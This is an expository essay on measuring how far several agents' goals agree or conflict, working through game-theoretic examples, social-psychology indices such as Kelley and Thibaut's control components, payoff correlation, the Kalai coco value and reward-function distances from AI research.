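# How the Goals of Several Agents Relate: When One Agent's Success Helps, Harms or Does Not Affect Another's

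## What it means for one agent's success to help or harm another's

When several agents pursue goals in the same setting, one agent's success can leave another better off, worse off or unaffected. An agent here is anything that chooses among options to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a firm, a state, an animal or a computer program. Two climbers on one rope succeed or fail together, while candidates for a single post cannot both get it. People reading in different corners of a library mostly don't affect each other.

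Most pairs of agents are harder to classify. A supplier and a customer, for example, both gain from a sale but disagree over the price. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, has one set of tools for such cases. Social psychology has another, developed from experiments on groups. Researchers who train several AI agents together use both. The vocabulary for these relationships has long been imprecise. In *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, the operations researcher Russell Ackoff (1962) complained that a vast literature contained almost no precise definitions and that writers mostly used "conflict" and "competition" interchangeably.

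### Utility functions and games

To calculate with an agent's goal, we write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and prefers gambles with a higher expected number (the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose Ana's utility function gives a week at the coast 10, a week in the mountains 4 and a week at home 0. The 4 means that she would be equally happy with the mountains for certain or a lottery with a 40% chance of the coast and a 60% chance of staying home, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

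The numbers are partly arbitrary. Doubling them all and adding 7 gives 27, 15 and 7. The lottery is then worth 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 7 = 15, which still equals the mountains. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive one, leaves all of Ana's choices unchanged. Other changes would alter some of her choices. Squaring the original numbers, for example, makes the lottery worth 40 and the mountains 16, which would describe somebody much fonder of risk. Ana's preferences therefore determine her utility function only up to shift and scale. As a result, a payoff of 4 to Ana and a payoff of 4 to Ben are not equal in any useful sense until someone has chosen a common scale.

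A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff (a utility) to each player for every combination of strategies. With two players and two strategies apiece, it fits in a table of four cells. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor separates two prisoners and makes both the same offer. A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Silence counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, confession as defecting. With Row's payoff first and Column's second:

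| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row whatever Column does (it "strictly dominates" cooperation), and the same holds for Column. So both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

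A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, and a player who alone switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Mutual defection is also the only outcome not on the frontier, because both players would gain by moving to mutual cooperation. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation. The argument for the dilemma doesn't require the two players' payoffs to share a common scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The dilemma would remain if all of Column's payoffs were multiplied by a hundred.

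The other recurring game is the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither strategy dominates. The best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt stag (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and the best reply to a hare hunter is to hunt hare (3 rather than 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Only the joint stag hunt is on the Pareto frontier, since every other outcome leaves at least one hunter worse off and neither better off.

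### Deutsch's three relations

Social psychologists came to the same subject from a different starting point. Morton Deutsch resumed his graduate studies shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology* (1999), he recalls that his dissertation began with worries about nuclear war and a picture of how the nations on the new United Nations Security Council might deal with one another. The theory he published in 1949 was more general and was meant to apply to individuals, groups and nations.

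The theory classifies goals by how reaching one affects the chances of reaching another. Two parties' goals may go together, so that each is more likely to reach its own when the other does. They may be opposed, so that one party's chances fall as the other's rise, which is what Deutsch means by competition. Or they may be independent. Deutsch derived his predictions about groups by assuming that members' actions succeed more often than they fail. He needed this assumption because a failed action has the opposite effect from a successful one: it harms a party whose goals go together with the actor's and helps a party whose goals are opposed.

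Payoffs describe these relations more exactly. When agents attain their goals together, the relation corresponds to a common-interest game, in which all players rank the outcomes identically. For example, two people who want a piano upstairs get 5 each if both lift and 0 each otherwise. When one agent's success blocks the other's, the relation corresponds to a constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. If that total is zero, the game is zero-sum. If two people divide ten coins and value each coin at 1, the possible results include (10, 0), (7, 3) and (5, 5), and one gains exactly what the other loses. But the scale of utility is arbitrary, and doubling the second person's numbers changes the totals to 10, 13 and 15 without changing either person's preferences. It is therefore sensible to say that two players are in pure opposition if some choice of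 scales makes their payoffs add up to a constant.

When two agents' goals are independent, their payoffs are unrelated. Suppose two gardeners on separate plots each get 1 if their own tomatoes ripen and 0 if not. The outcomes (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) can all occur, and one gardener's result doesn't help predict the other's. Neither needs the other's help or has reason to fear the other, unless a drought leaves enough water for only one plot.

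Mixed-motive games fall between common interest and pure opposition, because the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. In his chapter of West, Tjosvold and Smith (2005), *The Essentials of Teamworking*, Deutsch credits the term to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960 and says he already saw most conflicts as mixtures before he knew any game theory. One example is a fight over a garden hose between his five-year-old son and a friend, which Deutsch (2014) describes in *Cooperation, Competition, and Conflict*. Each boy wanted to water the garden first. They tugged, cried and came to blows, and neither got to water the flowers as he had wanted.

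The two boys' goals could be worded the same way, "to use the hose first", but their rankings of outcomes clashed, because the son going first was best for the son and worse for the friend. The clash was only partial. If each boy valued the first turn at 2, the second turn at 1 and the deadlock at 0, their payoffs would add up to 3 whichever boy went first, and to 0 if they fought. The game is therefore constant-sum if the deadlock is left out of the domain (the set of outcomes, actions and rules within which one compares the goals), and mixed-motive if it is included. Ackoff makes a similar observation about two tennis players, who are in conflict over who wins but both get the recreation they came for.

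The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both mixed-motive games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but they disagree about who should be the lone defector. In the stag hunt, both hunters rank hunting stag together highest, as in a common-interest game, but they disagree about who should hunt hare if only one does. Row prefers hunting hare while Column hunts stag (3 for Row) to the reverse (0 for Row), and Column has the opposite preference. A numerical score is needed to say how close a given game is to pure common interest or pure conflict.

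### Ranking, influence and benefit

Whether B is better off when A gets what it wants is a separate question from whether A and B rank the outcomes alike, and from whether A's actions change B's payoff. The three are easy to confuse because their answers often agree, but the answers can differ.

Two supporters of the same football club watch the cup final at home in different cities. They rank every possible score identically, so their goals agree completely, but nothing either of them does while watching affects the other.

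This distinction is central to a dispute in the study of human evolution. Some researchers had defined the "fitness interdependence" of two individuals as the extent to which their survival and reproduction rise and fall together, which amounts to a correlation. Syme and Balliet (2024), in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, reply that this definition covers only one of four dimensions, whether interests correspond or conflict. The other three are how much each individual's results depend on the other's behaviour, whether one depends more than the other, and how far the two must coordinate. The football supporters would score at the top on correspondence and at zero on dependence.

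How an agent pursues a goal can also affect another agent, even when its success makes no difference to the other. Ana wants her hedge, which grows under Ben's bedroom window, cut by Friday. She can cut it at noon or at six in the morning. The hour matters a good deal to Ben, but he does not care whether the hedge gets cut. If he wants to protect his sleep, he has reason to object to the early hour but not to Ana's goal.

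In the stag hunt, the hunters rank the outcomes differently, as shown above, but one's success can still help the other. When Row gets the result it wants most, both get 4. The hunters disagree only about outcomes that neither is aiming for. This disagreement matters if "success" includes results short of the best. If Row settles for a safe hare while Column hunts the stag, Row gets 3 and Column gets nothing.

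If two agents rank all outcomes identically, any change from one certain outcome to another that benefits A also benefits B, but a gamble that benefits A can still harm B. Suppose two partners both rank full success of a project above partial success, and partial success above failure. One values the three at 10, 1 and 0, the other at 10, 9 and 0. An even gamble between full success and failure is worth 5 to each of them. Replacing a certain partial success with this gamble would help the first partner, who values partial success at 1, and harm the second, who values it at 9. One partner can therefore be worse off when the other gets its way, even though they are in a common-interest game by the usual definition.

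Behaviour is a poor guide to whether one agent's success helps or harms another's. In the volume by West and colleagues, Deutsch mentions a husband and wife who quarrel over how to treat their son's mosquito bites. They may well have the same goal and disagree only about what works. Deutsch therefore uses "conflict" for incompatible activities and "competition" for opposed goals, so parties who want the same thing can still be in conflict.

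### Relations that run one way

A's success may help B while B's success harms A. Imagine a theatre with a struggling café next door, and three possible futures:

| Outcome | Theatre | Café |
|---|---|---|
| The theatre stays half empty | 5 | 0 |
| The theatre fills every night | 10 | 6 |
| The café takes over the building | 0 | 10 |

If the theatre starts out half empty and then gets the outcome it likes best, the crowds raise the café from 0 to 6. If the café gets the outcome it likes best instead, the theatre falls from 5 to 0. These effects depend partly on the starting point. Once the café has moved into the building, a return to full houses would leave it 4 worse off, so a claim that one party's success "helps" another is incomplete without a baseline.

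Ackoff uses the other party's absence as the baseline. His degree of cooperation is the value a party can expect with the other present, minus the value it can expect without it. A positive figure means cooperation, a negative one means conflict, and zero means that the other party makes no difference. Because he calculates the figure separately for each party, the two can differ, even in sign. Suppose the café can expect 0.6 beside the theatre and 0.4 without it, while the theatre can expect 0.5 beside the café and 0.6 without it. The café gains 0.2 from its neighbour and the theatre loses 0.1. Ackoff calls the difference between the two figures, here 0.3, the degree of exploitation. He labels it "benevolent" when both parties gain unequally, "malevolent" when both lose unequally, and "normal" when one gains and the other loses. Comparing the figures requires a common scale, so Ackoff makes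 each party's values add up to the same total, usually 1. A different convention would give a different degree of exploitation. His measure also captures the effect of the other party's presence rather than its success. The theatre might lose very little from having a café next door but lose everything if the café got what it wanted.

A record of who succeeded and when cannot reveal a one-sided relation. Suppose that over 100 weeks A reaches its goal in 50, B reaches its goal in 40, and both do so in 30. B then succeeds in 60% of the weeks in which A does and in 20% of the others, while A succeeds in 75% of the weeks in which B does and in 33% of the others. The percentages differ between the two comparisons, but the effects must have the same sign, because both depend on whether A and B succeed together more often than they would by chance. To detect that one agent helps and the other harms,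 an observer has to know how much each gains or loses in each outcome, or what would have happened to one agent had the other failed.

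## Setting up the comparison and tracing who affects whom

Before scoring how two agents' goals relate, an analyst has to decide which outcomes to include, how to weight them, what baseline to measure gains and losses from, and how to scale the two utility functions. Any of these decisions can change the result, sometimes from agreement to conflict, so it is best to make them before seeing a score.

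### Which outcomes to include

The fight over the garden hose was constant-sum or mixed-motive depending on whether we counted the deadlock as an outcome. Numerical scores can be just as sensitive to such choices. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an index of conflict. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) applies it to two players who prefer different agreements. If they fail to agree, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 2. One agreement gives them (4, 3) and the other gives them (3, 4).

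Axelrod's index is the share of the players' combined demands, above their no-agreement payoffs, that no outcome can satisfy. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, these demands fill the rectangle from (1, 2) to (4, 4), which has an area of 3 × 2 = 6. The players cannot reach only the corner where both get more than 3, which has an area of 1, so the index is 1/6.

Giving each player a third strategy adds two outcomes, one worth 6 to the first player and 2 to the second, and another worth 1 to the first and 5 to the second. The rectangle now extends to (6, 5) and has an area of 15, of which 10 is unattainable. The index rises to 2/3, although the two agreements and the no-agreement payoffs haven't changed. Hausken objects that the new outcomes are irrelevant because they aren't equilibria and neither player could get the other to accept them. That is a good reason to exclude them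 when predicting the bargaining, but a weaker one when measuring how far the players' wishes diverge, including wishes they can't enforce.

### How to weight them

In an online discussion, *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, participants looked for a number that would place any two-player game between pure conflict and common interest. One suggested the correlation between the players' payoffs, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the payoffs tend to rise together. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that this gives every cell of the payoff table equal weight, so cells that nobody would choose to reach can determine the result.

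Turner's own example hardly shows the effect, since the correlation in it is still 0.93. A stronger example is easy to build. Two friends want to meet, preferably at the café, but each could also stay at home and send the other 10 coins:

| | Café | Park | Send 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| **Park** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 10, −10 |
| **Send 10** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |

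Going out strictly dominates sending money, which leaves the sender at least 10 worse off whatever the other friend does. The correlation between the friends' payoffs is −0.98 across all nine cells, so their interests look almost completely opposed, but it is exactly 1 across the four cells in which both go out.

This is the argument for weighting outcomes by how likely the agents are to bring them about. Equal weights aren't neutral either. In criticising a method for choosing between equilibria, Hausken calls equal weighting "as arbitrary as any other choice of weights" unless a good argument supports it. Equal weighting also depends on how finely someone divides the options. If the table lists the park's two gates separately, the park counts for more.

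Weighting by likely play can hide real disagreement. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the system goes to A, and the user and the system seem to agree. If A becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, which the user likes least.

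They also tested how much the weights matter, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two functions always favour the same behaviour. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. They wrote a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when weighted by the moves of an expert, who has no reason to go near that spot, and 0.397 when weighted by a mixture of expert and random moves. The second figure was the better guide to how agents performed after training, since those that learned from Mirage scored about −30 on the true reward, against about −5 for those that learned from the true reward itself.

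Mirage is an extreme case because Gleave and colleagues designed it to break their method. For four reward functions produced by ordinary learning methods, the distance varied by less than a factor of two across the weightings, and their order stayed the same.

Their mathematical guarantee shows what the weights have to cover. If an agent with reward function R hands control to one that acts optimally for a different reward function, its loss is at most

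16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

D is the distance between the two functions, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. K has to be large enough that K times the weight of any move is at least the probability that either optimal agent makes that move at any given time. If an optimal agent makes some move half the time and the move has a weight of 0.001, K is at least 500, and even a small distance guarantees very little. If the move's weight is zero, no K is large enough, so there is no guarantee. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a similar bound for a newer distance under the same condition.

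Weighting by likely play also makes the score depend on the agents' skill as well as their goals. Suppose two business partners agree about every order their firm can fill today but would disagree bitterly about selling the firm. While they run it too badly to attract a buyer, a sale has almost no weight and their goals seem to match. As they get better at their jobs, a sale becomes more likely and the score falls, although their preferences haven't changed. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which studies AI systems acting on behalf of people, treats alignment and capabilities as separate quantities, both of which are needed for good outcomes.

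In the online discussion, some participants argued that payoffs are by definition what players try to maximise, which would rule out dominated choices. Turner did not want to assume that players always choose their best response. If players make mistakes, even the outcomes of foolish choices deserve some weight.

The right weights therefore depend on the question. Weighting by likely play is the natural choice for predicting how two particular agents, with their current abilities, will affect each other. For comparing their goals, it is better to follow Gleave and colleagues, who recommend spreading the weight broadly over whatever could plausibly happen and leaving out the impossible, such as teleporting through the wall.

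### What "better off" is measured from

A claim that one agent helps or harms another needs a baseline, as in the case of the theatre and the café, whereas a correlation doesn't, because adding a constant to an agent's payoffs leaves it unchanged. Ackoff's baseline is the other party's absence, but many others are possible. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) make a default action part of any question about harm, and point out that the default need not be doing nothing.

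Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default utility instead. Roughly, an event harms somebody if it causes an outcome worth less to them than the default. In one of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. Suppose Bob's utility is 10 if he escapes unhurt, 6 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default is the collision that would have happened had the car done nothing, steering into the fence left Bob 6 better off. But Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved and escaped injury, and compared with that default he is 4 worse off. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that people can disagree about the default, because this makes clear what the dispute is about.

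The obvious baseline is what would have happened otherwise, but it sometimes gives a counterintuitive answer. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, yet intuitively the drone harmed them. Comparing the outcome with a default in which the refugees survive fits that intuition better.

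In bargaining, the usual baseline is the no-agreement outcome, but it is debatable whether making that outcome worse reduces or increases conflict. If the no-agreement payoffs of the two bargainers with the agreements (4, 3) and (3, 4) fall from (1, 2) to (0, 0), Axelrod's index drops from 1/6 to 1/16, because the players now have more to gain together. Hausken argues that conflict should rise instead, because a player who fears deadlock is more inclined to give in, which tempts the other to insist. On his account, conflict should rise with the product of four differences. Two are what each player gains from getting its preferred agreement rather than the other one, and two are what each loses if deadlock replaces its less preferred agreement. That product rises from 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 to 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Axelrod's index describes how far the players' interests diverge, while Hausken wants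 to capture how likely they are to fight over them.

### Scale, and comparing utility between agents

Suppose a change raises Ana's utility by 4 and lowers Ben's by 2, so the total rises by 2. If we triple all of Ben's numbers, which doesn't change his preferences, he loses 6 and the total falls by 2. Whether the change improves welfare depends on how many of Ana's units equal one of Ben's, and we can't determine that from either person's choices.

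Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that comparing people's utilities is difficult because we can observe only our own feelings directly and have to infer everyone else's. He separates comparisons of utility differences from comparisons of utility levels. To give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, we need to compare differences, or how much the ticket would add to each friend's utility. Finding out which friend is worst off requires comparing levels.

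Adding up utilities requires common units but no common zero. If we add 100 to all of Ben's numbers, every total rises by 100 and the best outcome stays the best. Many conclusions need no comparison between people at all:

| Conclusion | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben rank the outcomes alike | None |
| An outcome is on the Pareto frontier | None |
| Ben does better in one outcome than in another | None |
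| Ana gains more than Ben loses | Differences |
| One outcome has higher total welfare | Differences |
| Ana is worse off than Ben | Levels |

Harsanyi thinks economists and philosophers have exaggerated the problem of comparing people's utilities. He imagines a function, the same for everybody, that gives a person's utility based on their circumstances and the traits that shape their tastes, such as their genes, education and experience. We know this function only roughly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure others get from an obscure kind of abstract art. Analysts often replace the judgement with a rule, such as setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Adding a new best or worst outcome then changes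 the units, so the choice of outcomes also affects the scale.

### Splitting a payoff table into three kinds of control

Once the table is ready, you can trace who affects whom with a method that the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published in 1978. It splits each player's payoffs into three parts. Actor control is how much a player's own choice changes that player's payoff, on average. Partner control is how much the other player's choice changes it. Joint control is how much that payoff depends on whether the two choose the same action or different ones.

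John and Mary each decide whether to share food:

| | Mary shares | Mary doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| **John shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **John doesn't share** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

John averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 when he shares and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 when he doesn't. Sharing lowers his average by 1, so his actor control is −1. He averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 when Mary shares and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 when she doesn't, so his partner control is +2. Joint control compares the diagonals. John averages 2.5 whether he and Mary do the same thing or different things, so his joint control is 0. Mary's figures are the same as John's.

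These components describe the table completely. John's average payoff over the four cells is 2.5. If both share, he loses half a point from that average for his own sharing (half of his actor control) and gains a point for Mary's (half of his partner control), which gives the 3 in the table. The components also show that when John keeps his food, he gains 1 and Mary loses 2.

Applying the same steps to the prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, gives actor control of 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, measured as the effect of cooperating, and partner control of 4 − 0.5 = +3.5. Joint control is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. These averages treat the other player's two choices as equally likely, so the choice of weights matters here too. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, which averages to 1.5 with equal weights.

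Kelley and Thibaut summarise the components in several indices. With AC, PC and JC for the three kinds of control, a player's degree of interdependence is

(PC² + JC²) / (AC² + PC² + JC²)

It runs from 0, when only the player's own choice matters, to 1, when everything depends on the partner's choice or on how the two choices combine. It is 4/5 = 0.8 for food sharing and 12.5/14.75 = 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma. The degree of correspondence between players 1 and 2 is

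2 × (AC₁PC₂ + AC₂PC₁ + JC₁JC₂) / (AC₁² + PC₁² + JC₁² + AC₂² + PC₂² + JC₂²)

The first product multiplies the effect of player 1's choice on player 1 by its effect on player 2. It is positive if the choice moves both payoffs in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. The index runs from −1 for complete conflict to +1 for complete agreement. Food sharing scores 2 × (−2 − 2 + 0)/10 = −0.8, and the prisoner's dilemma scores 2 × (−5.25 − 5.25 + 0.25)/29.5 = −0.69. Leaving out the components' signs would give +0.73 for the prisoner's dilemma, which would wrongly suggest that the prisoners' interests largely coincide.

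Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, notes that this index resembles a correlation. The two are equal when both players' payoffs vary by the same amount, but only the correlation stays the same when one player's payoffs are rescaled. Multiplying Mary's payoffs by ten changes the food-sharing index from −0.8 to −0.16, although the degree of interdependence stays at 0.8 for both players. The correspondence index therefore needs common units, but its sign can be interpreted without them because positive rescaling never changes it.

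A single index can also hide a difference between how one person affects another and how the other affects them. One of Borden's examples is a couple with a dirty apartment. The man dislikes cleaning (actor control −5) but is much happier if the woman cleans (partner control +9). She likes to clean (+4.5) and likes it when he does (+5.5). If each does what they prefer, she cleans, which helps him, and he doesn't, which harms her. With joint control of 0 for him and −2.5 for her, the degree of correspondence is +0.16, which suggests that their interests are almost unrelated.

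Borden has reservations about the method. "Control" here means an effect on satisfaction, not power to make the other person act. Components from differently built tables also may not be comparable. In a table about which film to see, doing the same thing means spending the evening together. In the cleaning table, two people who both avoid the chore may be in different places, so joint control measures something different in each table. Kelley and Thibaut themselves accepted that the method makes strong assumptions about the measurement scale, but proceeded as if these held.

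### When neither agent affects the other

Two people drinking from a large lake leave each other unaffected. Suppose each gets 5 from drinking and 0 from going without:

| | Mary drinks | Mary doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| **John drinks** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **John doesn't drink** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

John's actor control is 5. His partner control is 0 because he averages 2.5 whether or not Mary drinks, and his joint control is 0 because both diagonals average 2.5. The same holds for Mary, and both indices are 0.

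This conclusion requires both partner control and joint control to be zero. If John and Mary win 5 each for picking the same door and nothing otherwise, Mary's choice makes no difference to John on average, so his partner control is 0. But whichever door he picks, her choice decides whether he wins, so his joint control is 5. A correspondence of zero isn't enough either. If each holds a switch that gives the other 5 without changing their own payoff, the correspondence is 0 even though each depends entirely on the other. If all the payoffs in a table are the same, both formulas divide zero by zero. Participants in the discussion Turner started couldn't agree whether such a game is perfectly aligned or has no score.

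The independence at the lake can end without any change in what John and Mary want. Suppose a predator moves in nearby, and drinking is safe only while somebody keeps watch:

| | Mary drinks | Mary keeps watch |
|---|---|---|
| **John drinks** | −5, −5 | 5, 0 |
| **John keeps watch** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Only the payoffs for drinking at the same time have changed. John now averages 0 whether he drinks or watches, so his actor control is 0. He averages −2.5 when Mary drinks and 2.5 when she watches, so his partner control, the effect of her drinking rather than watching, is −5. His joint control is also −5, because he averages −2.5 when they do the same thing and 2.5 when they do different things. The degree of interdependence has risen from 0 to 1, and the degree of correspondence from 0 to 2 × 25/100 = 0.5. Each now needs the other as a lookout, and they disagree only about who should drink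 first.

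## Scoring how far two agents' goals agree

Turner opened the online discussion in 2021 by asking for a number that would place games like the prisoner's dilemma between the constant-sum and common-interest extremes. Turner also asked what information besides the payoff table would be needed to calculate it, and acknowledged that the question might be ill-posed.

Some of the people who replied saw nothing left for a measure of alignment to capture, because a payoff in game theory already includes everything a player cares about, such as sympathy, spite and reputation. On this view, the step from material results to utilities is what matters. Suppose two siblings divide ten coins. The game is constant-sum if each values only their own coins, but if each values the other's coins as much as their own, every division is worth 10 to both. An observer needs both the coins and the utilities to see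 how much the siblings care about each other, and a payoff table contains only one of the two.

That argument is about caring, but agents' goals can agree even if the agents don't care about each other. If two strangers both want the same piano moved upstairs, their utilities match, and a table of those utilities is enough to show it.

Turner had a different reason to think the payoff table might not be enough to score how far the players' goals agree. The table shows what the players want but not what they will do, and they may not choose a best response. In the stag hunt, one hunter might hunt hare even when the other hunts stag, which lowers the first hunter's payoff by 1 and the second's by 4. The table would be the same if the first hunter were reliable.

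Turner supervised a research project that took the question further. Its write-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, separates "global" scores, which depend only on the game, from "local" scores, which also depend on the players' strategies. By its criteria, a score should get the two extremes right and respond sensibly when the utilities are shifted or rescaled. The write-up does not identify a single correct measure, and the candidates below give very different scores for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

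### Payoff correlation

The correlation between the players' payoffs is the most familiar candidate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoffs over the four cells average 2.25. For each cell, we multiply Row's distance from that average by Column's:

| Outcome | Row's distance | Column's distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Only Column defects | −2.25 | 2.75 | −6.1875 |
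| Only Row defects | 2.75 | −2.25 | −6.1875 |
| Both defect | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5625 |

The products add up to −10.25. Each player's squared distances add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75 = −0.69. It is negative because the two cells in which one player exploits the other outweigh the two in which both do equally well.

In the stag hunt, the average payoff is 2.5 and the products are 2.25, −1.25, −1.25 and 0.25. They add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

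A score of 0 is strange for a game whose players agree on the best outcome. The hunters get it because two effects cancel out, not because their interests are unrelated, as those of the two people drinking from the lake are. Kelley and Thibaut's components show both effects. Switching from stag to hare raises a hunter's own payoff by 1 on average and lowers the other's by 2, which sets their interests against each other. But both get 2 more on average when they hunt the same animal. With actor control of −1, partner control of 2 and joint control of 2, the degree of correspondence is 2 × (−2 − 2 + 4)/18 = 0.

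The correlation of zero also depends on the exact payoffs. If the joint stag hunt paid 10 each instead of 4, the correlation would be 0.83, and if it paid 3.5, it would be −0.17. Even the sign depends on how much better the stag is, although each hunter ranks the outcomes the same way in all three versions and the equilibria are the same. Adding a duplicate of the stag strategy for each player in the original game also raises the correlation, from 0 to 0.16.

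Weighting the outcomes by how often they occur in actual play solves some of this but creates another problem. If both hunters always hunt stag, only one outcome occurs. Their payoffs never vary, so the covariance is 0 and the correlation is undefined, even though both hunters get the outcome they most want.

Correlation does help to separate how far two agents' goals agree from how much each agent affects the other's result. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, describe a sales manager and a credit manager who must each approve or reject an order. Each manager's own decision changes that manager's result by 6, and the other's decision changes it by 3. When the customer is reliable, both managers want both to approve, and the correlation is 0.8. When the customer is a doubtful credit risk, the sales manager wants both to approve and the credit manager wants both to reject, and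 the correlation is −0.8. The degree of interdependence is 9/45 = 0.2 in both cases. Victor and Blackburn use the example to argue against an older assumption in organisation theory, that conflict between departments grows in proportion to how much they depend on each other.

A correlation also summarises all the outcomes in one number, so two agents can have a high correlation and still disagree sharply about a few extreme outcomes.

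### Splitting a game into common and opposed parts

Instead of placing a game between the two extremes, we can take it apart into one game of each kind. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, do this with simple arithmetic. If an outcome gives the first player A and the second player B, the common part gives both of them (A + B)/2. The zero-sum part gives the first player (A − B)/2 and the second (B − A)/2. Adding the parts together restores the original payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma:

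| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

One way to score agreement is to calculate how much of the variation in payoffs belongs to the common part. Row's payoffs in the common part differ from their average by 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −1.25, and the squares of these differences add up to 2.25. The squares for the zero-sum part add up to 12.5, so the common share is 2.25/14.75, or about 15%. In the stag hunt both sums are 4.5, so the common share is 50%.

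These figures are the correlation in another form. Suppose both players' payoffs have variance v and their correlation is r. The variance of (A + B)/2 is then (v + v + 2rv)/4 = v(1 + r)/2, and the variance of (A − B)/2 is v(1 − r)/2. The two add up to v, so the common share is

(1 + r)/2

A correlation of −0.69 gives a common share of 15%, and a correlation of 0 gives 50%. If the variances differ, the formula uses twice the covariance divided by the sum of the variances instead of r. In a two-by-two game, that quantity equals Kelley and Thibaut's degree of correspondence. The common share, like their index, therefore requires both agents' payoffs to be in the same units. Multiplying Column's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten raises the common share from 15% to 43%, although the correlation remains −0.69.

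Kalai and Kalai use the split differently, to work out what two players should each receive if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Under their cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, both players first receive the highest payoff in the common part. Then one pays the other the value of the zero-sum part, which is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee there against an opponent trying to minimize it.

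In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The beach is the better choice for each vendor whatever the other does, so both go there and make $300 and $100. Together they would make $680 instead of $400 if the first vendor went to the beach and the second to the airport. In the zero-sum part, the first vendor can guarantee $100 by going to the beach. The coco value is therefore half of $680 plus $100 for the first vendor, or $440, and half of $680 minus $100 for the second, or $240. To reach it, the first vendor takes the beach, makes $600 and pays $160 to the second, who makes $80 at the airport. Each ends up $140 better off than if they had competed.

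The correlation between the vendors' payoffs is −0.04 and the common share is 49%. A contract would be worth $280 a day, but neither figure reflects this.

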